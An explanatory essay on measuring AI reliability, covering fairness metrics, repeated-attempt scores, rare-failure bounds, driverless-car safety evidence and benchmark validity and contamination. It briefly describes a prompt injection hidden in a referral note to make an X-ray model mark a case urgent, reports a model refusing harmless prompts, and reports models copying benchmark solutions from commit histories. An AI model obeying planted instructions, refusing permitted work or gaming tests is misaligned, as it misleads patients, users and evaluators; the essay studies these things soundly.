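Average performance is the wrong measure for deliberate attacks, because an attacker needs to find only one input that makes the system fail and can then reuse it. It is more useful to measure how often attackers with a given amount of time and access succeed. Someone could attack the hospital's X-ray queue, for example, by hiding a line in a referral note that tells the model to rate the case as urgent, which could move a patient ahead of sicker people. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their robustness measures, and NIST discusses them under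 security and resilience. A high robustness ratio should therefore not reassure anyone about attacks unless the testers say they tried some.

Robustness seems to be improving more slowly than accuracy, although the evidence is indirect. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new releases, while accuracy rose. Their reliability score averages robustness, predictability and consistency (whether repeated runs give the same result), so the slow progress might be mostly in predictability and consistency.

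### Fairness

Testers measure fairness mainly by calculating the same figures separately for each group of people. Suppose the hospital's model is right for 94% of 900 patients X-rayed on the main scanner, and for 74% of 100 patients who are too ill to leave their beds and need the portable machine. It is right for 846 + 74 = 920 of the 1,000 patients, or 92%. If it were as accurate for the second group as for the first, the overall figure would be 94%, so a 20-point gap between the groups lowers the average by only two points.

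For this reason, Microsoft recommends reporting worst-group accuracy, here 74%, next to the average. The 74% is less certain than the average because the smaller group has only 100 patients, so chance alone could shift it by about nine points either way.

Accuracy by group can still hide a difference that matters. Take two groups of 100 patients, each with 20 who are ill, and a model that makes ten errors in each group. In the first group all ten errors are misses, so half of the ill patients go unnoticed. In the second all ten are false alarms, so one healthy patient in eight gets an unnecessary second look. Both groups have an accuracy of 90%. The remedy is to calculate the error rates within each group:

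FNR for a group = missed cases in the group ÷ people in the group who have the condition

FPR for a group = false alarms in the group ÷ people in the group who don't have it

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison with models very like the hospital's in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They tested vision-language models that detect disease in chest X-rays on five datasets from around the world and compared them with board-certified radiologists. The models missed disease more often than the radiologists did in disadvantaged groups, such as women and Black patients, and did even worse for Black women. Analysing sex and race only separately would have understated the gap for Black women.

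Without the comparison with radiologists, a gap between groups could simply mean that some patients' images are harder to read. The comparison doesn't explain why the models did worse, though. The researchers found a good deal of demographic information in the models' internal representations, so the models could be using a patient's race or sex as a shortcut, but this finding doesn't prove that they do.

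Testers can't calculate an error rate when a prompt has no right answer. Microsoft describes a study in which DALL-E 2, an older image generator, produced 500 images for prompts such as "a photo of a chief executive officer". Human annotators perceived none of the people in them as female. No single image is an error, so the tester has to compare the whole set with some reference. The obvious choices are the actual share of women among chief executives and an even split. Choosing between them requires a judgement about what the generator should do.

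### When fairness criteria conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both statements were true. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how they could be in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

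FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who have the condition or go on to reoffend. The identity follows from counting. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 500 have the condition. A model with an FNR of 0.2 finds 400 of them. If its PPV is 0.8, those 400 are 80% of the people it flags, so it flags 500 people in total, 100 of them wrongly. Those 100 are among the 500 people without the condition, so the FPR is 100/500, or 0.20.

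A second group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 0.2, with the same PPV and FNR. The model finds 160 of the 200 people with the condition and raises 200 alarms, of which 40 are false. The other 800 people don't have the condition, so the FPR is 0.05. An alarm is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model misses the same share of cases, but a healthy person in the first group is four times as likely to get a false alarm. Lowering the first group's FPR to 0.05 without missing more cases would require a PPV of 0.94 there, and an alarm would then be more likely to be correct in the first group than in the second.

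When base rates differ, a model that makes errors cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both groups. No training method can avoid this, because it follows from arithmetic. But a better model can reduce the conflict. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the two false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%. The ratio would still be four to one, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 3.75.

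The usual reply to Chouldechova's result is that nobody needs all the criteria at once, because the use determines which one matters. A false alarm from COMPAS could help keep someone in jail, so there is a strong case for equal false positive rates. A false alarm in the X-ray queue makes a radiologist look at a healthy patient's image sooner than necessary, which does that patient no harm and slightly delays the others. A miss could kill someone, so the hospital has good reason to insist on similar miss rates for old and young patients and to tolerate a difference in false alarms. NIST likewise says that fairness standards may vary by application.

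This reply is convincing for the X-ray queue, where one kind of error is much worse than the other. It is weaker when both are serious. A false alarm for cancer can lead to unnecessary surgery, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is worse than a missed tumour. The reply also depends on the recorded base rates being correct. If doctors had long overlooked a disease in one group, its recorded base rate there would be too low, and every figure calculated from those records would be wrong too.

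### Trade-offs and combined scores

Improving one property can make another worse. Suppose the hospital's model learned to decline its 30 hardest images from the portable machine, and that it would have misread 20 of them. It would then read 64 of the remaining 70 correctly, or 91%, which would nearly close the accuracy gap with the main scanner. But 30% of the sickest patients would get no draft. The outcome may be excellent if a radiologist reads those images straight away, but bad if they go to the back of the queue.

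Accuracy and robustness can also conflict, as NIST notes. For example, a baby in a photograph is a good clue that the small object is a pacifier. A model that stopped using this clue would do better on photographs of pacifiers in shops but might do slightly worse on family photographs. Microsoft reports that training CLIP to separate the concepts of babies and pacifiers improved its worst-group accuracy. Whether that improvement is worth a small loss in average accuracy depends on which photographs the model will be used on.

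Combined scores conceal these choices. On the September version of AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon had a net score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra had 43. Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, while Astra had 63% and 51%. A reader who saw only the net scores would have thought the two models interchangeable. Artificial Analysis now includes accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components of its Intelligence Index, but gives the hallucination rate a weight of only 5%. If GPT-6.2 Astra guessed as rarely as Argon, and nothing else changed, its index would rise by less than three points out of 100, though the change would matter far more than that to someone looking up the dose of a drug.

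Rabanser and colleagues combine robustness, consistency and predictability into one average but exclude safety, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well on average. They treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

Some benchmarks build such a constraint into the scoring. AutomationBench-AA, in which agents carry out office work in simulated business software, gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a rule, however much of the work it completes. A hospital could similarly set a limit for each property, such as a maximum miss rate for every age group and a minimum robustness ratio for images from the portable machine, and reject any model that failed even one. NIST leaves threshold values to human judgement, so someone would still have to decide how many missed collapsed lungs among patients over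 80 the hospital will accept.

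## How consistently do models succeed, and how many tests show that failures are rare?

A limit on missed collapsed lungs is useful only if the hospital can check whether the model stays within it. This is hard because a model can give different outputs for the same image, so a single run may mislead, and because the worst failures may be too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size.

### Counting repeated attempts

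Suppose the hospital runs its model six times on one X-ray and five of the six drafts are right. A single attempt then succeeds 5/6 of the time, or 83%. Two other figures describe several attempts together. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If c of n runs were correct, testers estimate both by counting the ways to draw k runs from the n:

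pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. Only one run failed, so every choice includes a correct draft and pass@4 is 1. Only five of the 15 choices avoid the failed run, so pass^4 for the same runs is 5/15, or 1/3.

Pass@k suits work where a success is easy to recognise, such as programming with tests that reject bad code. The X-ray queue needs pass^k because nobody knows which draft is right until a radiologist has checked them.

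Neither figure follows from average accuracy. One model might always be right on five-sixths of the images and always wrong on the rest, while another is right in five of six runs on every image. Both are 83% accurate, but pass^4 is 83% for the steady model and 33% for the erratic one. Running the erratic model several times and taking a majority vote would remove many of its errors. This would not help the steady model, but the hospital might find out what the images it gets wrong have in common and send those straight to a radiologist.

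### Easy questions, sixteen attempts

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied pass^k to questions that most people find easy. One shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark has 544 prompts, 316 of them with an image, in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change names, wording or layout but require the same skill. The Google researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt, without search or other tools.

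Their main measure, family pass^4, multiplies the pass^4 of the four prompts in a family to give the probability that all 16 attempts succeed, four on each prompt. A model that gets 23 of its 24 runs right in a family is 96% accurate, but its family pass^4 is only 1/3.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
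| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts had to succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29 points behind on all 16. Claude's refusals to answer some harmless prompts account for 4.4 of those 29 points.

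Much of the drop comes simply from requiring success on every attempt. If a model succeeded on 97% of attempts and its failures fell at random, it would succeed on all 16 attempts only 61% of the time. The top five did far better than that because their failures were concentrated on a few prompts. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, whose scores imply that it failed about 11 of the 544 prompts on nearly every run and got almost all the others right every time, so asking it again would rarely have helped. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and half from variation between runs.

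Leading models solve almost every task family at least once, but Kelly and colleagues seem too generous in concluding from this that the models rarely fail for lack of underlying ability. A model that solves three versions of a counting problem and fails the fourth six times out of six probably lacks some ability that the fourth version requires. The results also show that solving one version is weak evidence that a model will solve the next. Gemini 4 Carbon's score for all 16 attempts was only about three points higher than it would have been if its failures on the four prompts were unrelated.

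Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Most often the models misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. This is partly because more than half the prompts have images, but the models were also less reliable on those prompts. The top nine models succeeded on all 16 attempts for 83% to 97% of text families and 64% to 89% of families with images. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions. The breakdown of causes is approximate because a language model assigned them, though a second model from another company put the visual share at 72%.

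More reasoning before answering helped much less with images than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort lifted its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. A likely explanation is that a model that miscounts four mugs as five then bases its reasoning on the wrong count. The benchmark has no X-rays, so it offers only limited evidence about the hospital's use, but it would be unwise to assume that a higher effort setting will fix misread images.

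The 85.8% does not estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. They chose the variants in a similar way. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the prompts were finished, so the questions were not picked to defeat those 16, but they still come from areas where recent models were weak.

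The study also does not show that people are more reliable. Four people answered each original question, working alone without a calculator, and the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three got right. Even after this selection, which favours the human score, individuals correctly answered 90.8% of the final original questions. The best models scored higher on a single attempt, and no one measured how often a person would get all 16 right.

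### Agents over repeated runs

Agents have more ways to be inconsistent because they take many steps and can change things as they go. The 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors.

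The researchers ran each task five times in its original form and also tried five rewordings, failing tools and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the record for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount. The researchers used these results to calculate twelve metrics: four of consistency, three of robustness, three of predictability and two of safety.

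The main consistency metric averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that approves a valid refund request on three of five identical attempts scores (0.2)², or 0.04, on that task. An agent scores 1 if it always approves the request or always refuses it.

The slight rise in reliability, which lagged well behind accuracy, came mostly from the airline tasks, with hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they had just solved. They tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and their costs varied a good deal. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

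Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models. Since well-calibrated confidence ratings aren't necessarily useful, the researchers also measured the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. On GAIA this probability did not improve noticeably, and it fell for some of the newest models. A hospital that wanted to send only doubtful drafts for a second reading would need this probability to be high.

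In the robustness tests, most agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but some failed when a user phrased the same request differently. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question can start an entirely different search.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the metrics. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes more useful, but its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0. Scores for coping with faults were already near the maximum, so they could hardly rise. The finding that agents fail on repeats of tasks they can solve doesn't depend on either metric.

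The study has other limits. With only 26 tasks, a single task changes accuracy by nearly four percentage points. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, and another might have given quite different results. They set the models' temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word) to zero where they could, which they note may make agents look more reliable than at the settings that give the best accuracy. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than nearly all of those in *Humanity's First Exam*.

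Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that measuring reliability will become redundant as models improve. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can state 100% confidence every time without being wrong. They accept this for a perfect model, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The objection is stronger for easy questions. In Kelly and colleagues' results, ranking the models by one attempt gives almost the same order as ranking them by all 16. But even if more capable models are more reliable, someone still has to measure how reliable they are. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a helpful assistant to a person who checks its work. If the hospital let its model clear routine X-rays without a radiologist, it might want to know that serious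 errors happen less than once in 100,000 images, and no score in this section comes close to showing that.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system has run n times without a failure. Let p be its true failure rate, and suppose that each run is an independent draw from the cases it will meet in use. The probability of seeing no failures is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Any higher rate would make the record even less likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

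n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 474,000.

A test counts only if the failure could occur in it. To show that its model misses fewer than 1% of collapsed lungs, the hospital needs to test it on 300 collapsed lungs, and the model must detect all of them. If one X-ray in 200 shows a collapsed lung, the hospital must collect about 60,000 X-rays to find that many. By the same rule, a model with a perfect score on a 544-question benchmark could still fail on one in 180 similar questions.

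Real tests usually support a weaker bound than the formula gives, because their trials are not independent. Six runs on each of 544 prompts make 3,264 trials, which would give a bound of about 0.1% if they were independent. But GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always gave the same result when it saw the same prompt again, so the extra runs provide very little information about how it would do on new questions. Results on similar prompts are also correlated, though less strongly. Kelly and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.2 within a family of prompts, and at 0.2, 544 prompts in groups of four provide about as much information as 340 unrelated ones. Medical images have the same problem when several come from one patient, or when all the difficult ones come from one machine.

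A new version of the model is a bigger difficulty, because the bound applies only to the system that was tested. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their benchmark, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A hospital with 300,000 trials without a failure on the old model would have had none on the new one. Performance can change considerably between versions. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in all 16 attempts on 73.7% of families, compared with 49.7% for Fable 5.1. A new version may well be better, as this one was, but a 24-point difference is a reason not to apply one version's failure rate to the next.

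The use can change while the model stays the same, as when the hospital opens a children's ward. The standard definition of reliability, which specifies a period and conditions, assumes that engineers know what demands the system will face. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents have no fixed range of demands. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so it is unclear what population the n trials were supposed to represent.

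### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are an easier case than agents because everyone agrees that a death is a failure, and there are good records of how often human drivers cause one. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much test driving would show that the cars were as safe as human drivers. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

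That is the minimum, and it assumes the cars never kill anyone. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving before release to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so a few million miles would be enough to learn something about their rate.

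Critics have corrected two details of RAND's estimates, but neither correction changes the conclusion much. The blog Driverless Future objected that the report should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, which would raise the minimum from 275 million miles to 291 million. Two deaths in the same collision are not independent failures. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised RAND's estimate that showing a 20% improvement over human drivers would take 5 billion miles, because the calculation uses a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure doesn't use that distribution. The paper proposed a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes.

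The largest body of evidence discussed here comes from Waymo. In September 2026, the company reported that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June, mostly with paying passengers. It calculated that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. These are the company's own figures, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also found fewer crashes. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

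The evidence is therefore strong on injuries but still thin on deaths, even though the total mileage is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's announcement gives no separate count of them. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a doubtful standard for these cars because they drive only on city roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Waymo compares its crash rates with those of people driving on surface streets.

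The 270 million miles also cover a system that keeps changing. They come from five metropolitan areas, while Waymo has been preparing to drive without a specialist on board in four more cities and fitting its technology to a new model of car. Engineers have to judge how many of the old miles should count for the new car in Denver. But the cars' record also shows how staged release can produce evidence about rare failures. Waymo started with limited service, measured the more common kinds of crash, and expanded as the results came in.

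### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three is based only on a system's record, as if nothing else were known about it. Researchers who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem think this is unrealistic, because nobody puts a car on the road without taking many precautions. One of them explains in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that they instead ask how much safe driving adds to engineers' existing confidence.

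A simplified example shows how much this can help. Suppose engineers are sure that a system fails either once in 100,000 uses or once in 10,000. The system would have a 74% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure at the lower rate, and a 5% chance at the higher one. After 30,000 clean trials, engineers who began 90% sure of the lower rate would be 99% sure, with a tenth of the trials needed under the rule of three. Engineers who began 10% sure would reach only 62%. The same researcher warns that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the starting confidence. Tests of the brakes and sensors can provide that starting confidence for a car, but it is harder to say what would provide it for a neural network whose workings nobody can follow.

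Testers can also look for failures where they are most likely. GlobalSpec lists accelerated testing, simulators and tests of chosen scenarios among RAND's suggestions. Suppose that 1% of the hospital's images come from the portable machine in poor conditions, and that all serious errors happen there. Then 3,000 trials on such images without a serious error bound the error rate among them at 1 in 1,000, and the rate over all images at 1 in 100,000. This takes one-hundredth of the usual number of trials. The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the other 99% of images are safe, which these trials don't test.

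Testers can also extrapolate from near misses, much as hydrologists estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Suppose the model gives each image an urgency score from 0 to 100 and flags everything that scores 10 or more. Among 1,000 collapsed lungs, 100 score below 50, ten score below 40 and one scores below 30. Each ten-point drop cuts the number tenfold, so if the pattern continues, about one collapsed lung in 100,000 will score below 10 and be missed. The rule of three, applied to the same 1,000 images, could only show that the miss rate is below 3 in 1,000.

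Extrapolation can miss failures because they may not lie at the end of any trend. A model that handles every ordinary case could still score zero on an image that the software loads upside down. *Humanity's First Exam* has examples of such sudden failures. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, while the other three prompts together accounted for 11. Nobody could have predicted this from the scores on the other three. Extrapolation is more useful for finding out that a system is too dangerous than for showing that it is safe, because a bad trend is a warning even if the exact forecast is wrong.

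For systems with several safeguards, engineers can estimate the failure rate of each part and combine them. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone could never demonstrate this, since the rule of three would require 3 billion hours without such a failure. If the X-ray model misses one collapsed lung in 300 and a radiologist independently misses one in 300, both will miss the same one in 90,000. Testing each on about 900 collapsed lungs without a miss would be enough to support those two rates.

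The combined failure rate assumes that the safeguard fails independently of the model. A second AI model would be a poor safeguard if it failed on the same images, and Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to fail on the same prompts. Radiologists aren't independent of the model either if they hurry through images it has ranked as routine. The hospital could measure this by taking archived images of collapsed lungs that the model had missed, mixing them into an ordinary queue in the model's order, and counting how many the radiologists catch. If they miss one in ten, the combined failure rate is one in 3,000.

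## When does a benchmark score support a claim about real use?

All these estimates assume that the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle, but a vendor's evidence often comes from quite different cases. Suppose the vendor reports that its model answered 90% of 200 medical exam questions correctly, and concludes that the system will help the hospital's doctors read referrals, each containing a chest X-ray and a note. The score measures only the model's answers to those questions, so the vendor is inferring that the system will help doctors read referrals.

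### What a score can justify

Psychologists face the same problem when they test people. An employer who gives applicants an intelligence test wants to know whether they will do the job well, not whether they can complete number sequences. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, holds that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores rather than to the test itself. NIST similarly ties validation to a specific intended use.

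In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply Kane's approach to machine learning in four steps. A researcher states what she wants to infer from a score, lists the conditions under which the inference would hold, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the claim to fit the evidence. A broad claim usually rests on several smaller inferences, which Kane compares to the spans of a bridge, and one weak inference can undermine the claim however strong the others are.

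The most basic inference, generalisation, goes from a model's score on the test questions to its score on further questions of the same kind. It holds if the questions are independent of the model (for example, the model wasn't trained on them), if they are a random sample from one source, and if there are enough of them. Extrapolation extends the claim to other tests of the same ability, so performance has to stay similar when the data, the exact task or the scoring changes. Conceptualisation goes from the tests to the ability itself. It depends mostly on argument about whether the questions capture the ability and cover its range, and whether the scoring rewards the right things.

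A decision inference goes from a model's performance to an action. It requires a decision rule that reflects the real gains and losses, is fair to different groups and has no harmful side effects. Freiesleben and Zezulka also discuss predictability, where uniformly poor scores are used to infer that no model could do much better. This inference requires a wide variety of models, plenty of data and measurements of everything relevant.

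Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a contest in which models sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When other researchers later rebuilt the test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The scoring was also rather odd, because a model could make five guesses per photograph and only one had to match the label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counted as correct, while a list that included two other kinds of schnauzer but not the miniature was wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is good evidence about which models classify images better, but not about how often a model will be right on other images, which is what a hospital needs to know about its model.

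### Links that don't join up

A claim about real use may lack support even when there is evidence for every step leading to it from a benchmark score. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) explains that one study's finding may not match the next study's starting point. Reynolds therefore describes the start and end of each step by five features: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. Two steps connect only if all five features match where the steps meet, or if somebody has shown that a mismatch does no harm.

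Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers who review drafts from a research tool built on it catch 99% of the invented citations. Both findings could be sound, but a fifth of the final memos might still omit a decisive case, because the benchmark didn't test the tool's search and the lawyers checked only the citations in the draft. In a similar real example, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues then tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for both.

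Even links that match on all five features can give a wrong prediction. Suppose radiologists catch 90% of the errors in drafts from a range of models. They catch 98% of the obvious errors, which make up five in six, but only half of the rest, which are omissions in fluent prose. The vendor's model has the best exam score of the group and makes only four errors per 100 drafts, but three of the four are omissions. The average catch rate predicts that radiologists will miss 0.4 errors per 100 drafts, but the true figure is about 1.5. The measurements are all correct, but the prediction fails because the catch rate depends on which model wrote the draft.

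In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes rating an agent evaluation's tasks, simulated users and grading from 0 to 1 and multiplying the ratings. An evaluation rated 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75 would then keep at most 42% of its validity. Caban presents this only as a heuristic, and it is a useful reminder that imperfections accumulate. But one rating is a distance between two sets of tasks and another is the agreement between graders, so it is hard to say what the 42% is a percentage of.

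Customer service agents can face a different population in real use than in testing. τ-bench, the simulated airline help desk, uses a language model to play the customer. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), 13 of 25 validated tasks involve a customer who pushes the agent to break company policy. Real customers will start trying this as soon as a company deploys an agent, and an agent that gives in to pressure could do much worse with them than its benchmark score would lead the company to expect. The choice of model to play the customer also affects results. Caban cites a study of τ-bench's retail tasks in which this choice changed agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points.

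### From the exam to the hospital

The vendor's claim needs at least seven links. The table adapts an example from Reynolds about a law firm.

| From | To | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 exam questions | Other questions from the same exam | Checks that the model had not seen the questions, and a margin of error |
| Exam questions in text | This hospital's referrals, each an X-ray with a note | A random sample of its referrals, with correct findings that two radiologists agree on before seeing any drafts |
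| The model alone | The vendor's whole system | Results for the exact version the hospital would buy, with its own prompts and software |
| The system's drafts | Doctors' final readings | Comparable referrals that doctors read with and without drafts, with errors and minutes recorded |
| Patients on the main scanner | Patients on the portable machine | Separate results for each |
| This version, this winter | Later versions and seasons | Referrals from a later period, and a new test after each update |
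| Fewer errors or faster readings | A decision to use the system | A comparison with other options, including no system at all |

The exam score contributes only to the first link. A study of the hospital's own referrals would supply the next four links directly, without using the exam score. Reynolds calls this replacement. A good result in that study wouldn't validate the exam, because testing one system can't show whether higher exam scores go with better readings. Showing that would require testing several systems on the same referrals.

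Reynolds also uses invented figures to show how such a study could support different decisions about different uses. The law firm will accept defects in up to 3% of memos after a lawyer has reviewed them, and it tests 200 requests of each type. For questions about termination clauses, 38 drafts have defects but only one final memo does. The 95% upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the firm can use the tool for these questions. When testers add irrelevant cases to the search results, two final memos have defects and the bound rises to 3.11%, which leaves open whether the tool meets the 3% limit under those conditions. For questions about notice periods, 18 final memos have defects, so the firm should not use the tool for those, however well it does on termination clauses. The hospital could similarly approve the system for the main scanner and reject it for the portable machine.

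### How researchers build benchmarks

Few benchmarks come with the evidence needed for even the early links. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined benchmarks' construct validity, meaning how far a test measures the ability it is said to measure. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by a language model left 522, and 29 experts kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. An expert then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

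Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure. But 47.8% of the definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness, so only about two papers in five had a widely accepted definition. Just 17.1% drew any tasks at random from a defined range, although 55.2% deliberately chose at least some tasks to cover one, which can also be sound. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, which can distort results in ways that are easy to overlook. For instance, people who write exams for students without calculators choose convenient numbers, so a model's score on such an exam is weak evidence of how well it does arithmetic with awkward ones. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models.

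These percentages are approximate. Two experts reviewed 46 of the papers separately, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at a conference, and many of the tests that companies advertise today are more recent.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Researchers should define the ability, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check for contamination, report uncertainty, analyse models' errors and justify the claim that the test measures something important. Keeping other skills from affecting the score is hard. In *VHELM*, for example, some open models scored almost nothing on everyday photographs because they ignored the answer format, and 21.1% of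 the reviewed benchmarks require a structured format.

They apply this checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for school mathematics. They are less sure that it measures logical reasoning, another ability its creators mention. Models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems are in their training data.

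### Contamination and faulty answer keys

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It has helped to end the use of SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks. OpenAI released this set of 500 problems from real open-source software in August 2024. A model receives a bug report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes tests that the model can't see. For a while, most developers reported their scores on it when they announced a new model.

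OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each model could recite the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only" that wasn't in the problem description, and the model's reasoning included information about the option from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the benchmark score, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

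The hidden tests were often wrong as well. Engineers examined 138 problems that an older model, o3, didn't reliably solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't specify.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI, but withdrew that advice less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's review had found that about 30% of the tasks were flawed. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. OpenAI says that faults like these are now easier to find because better models can inspect tests and fixes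 in far greater depth.

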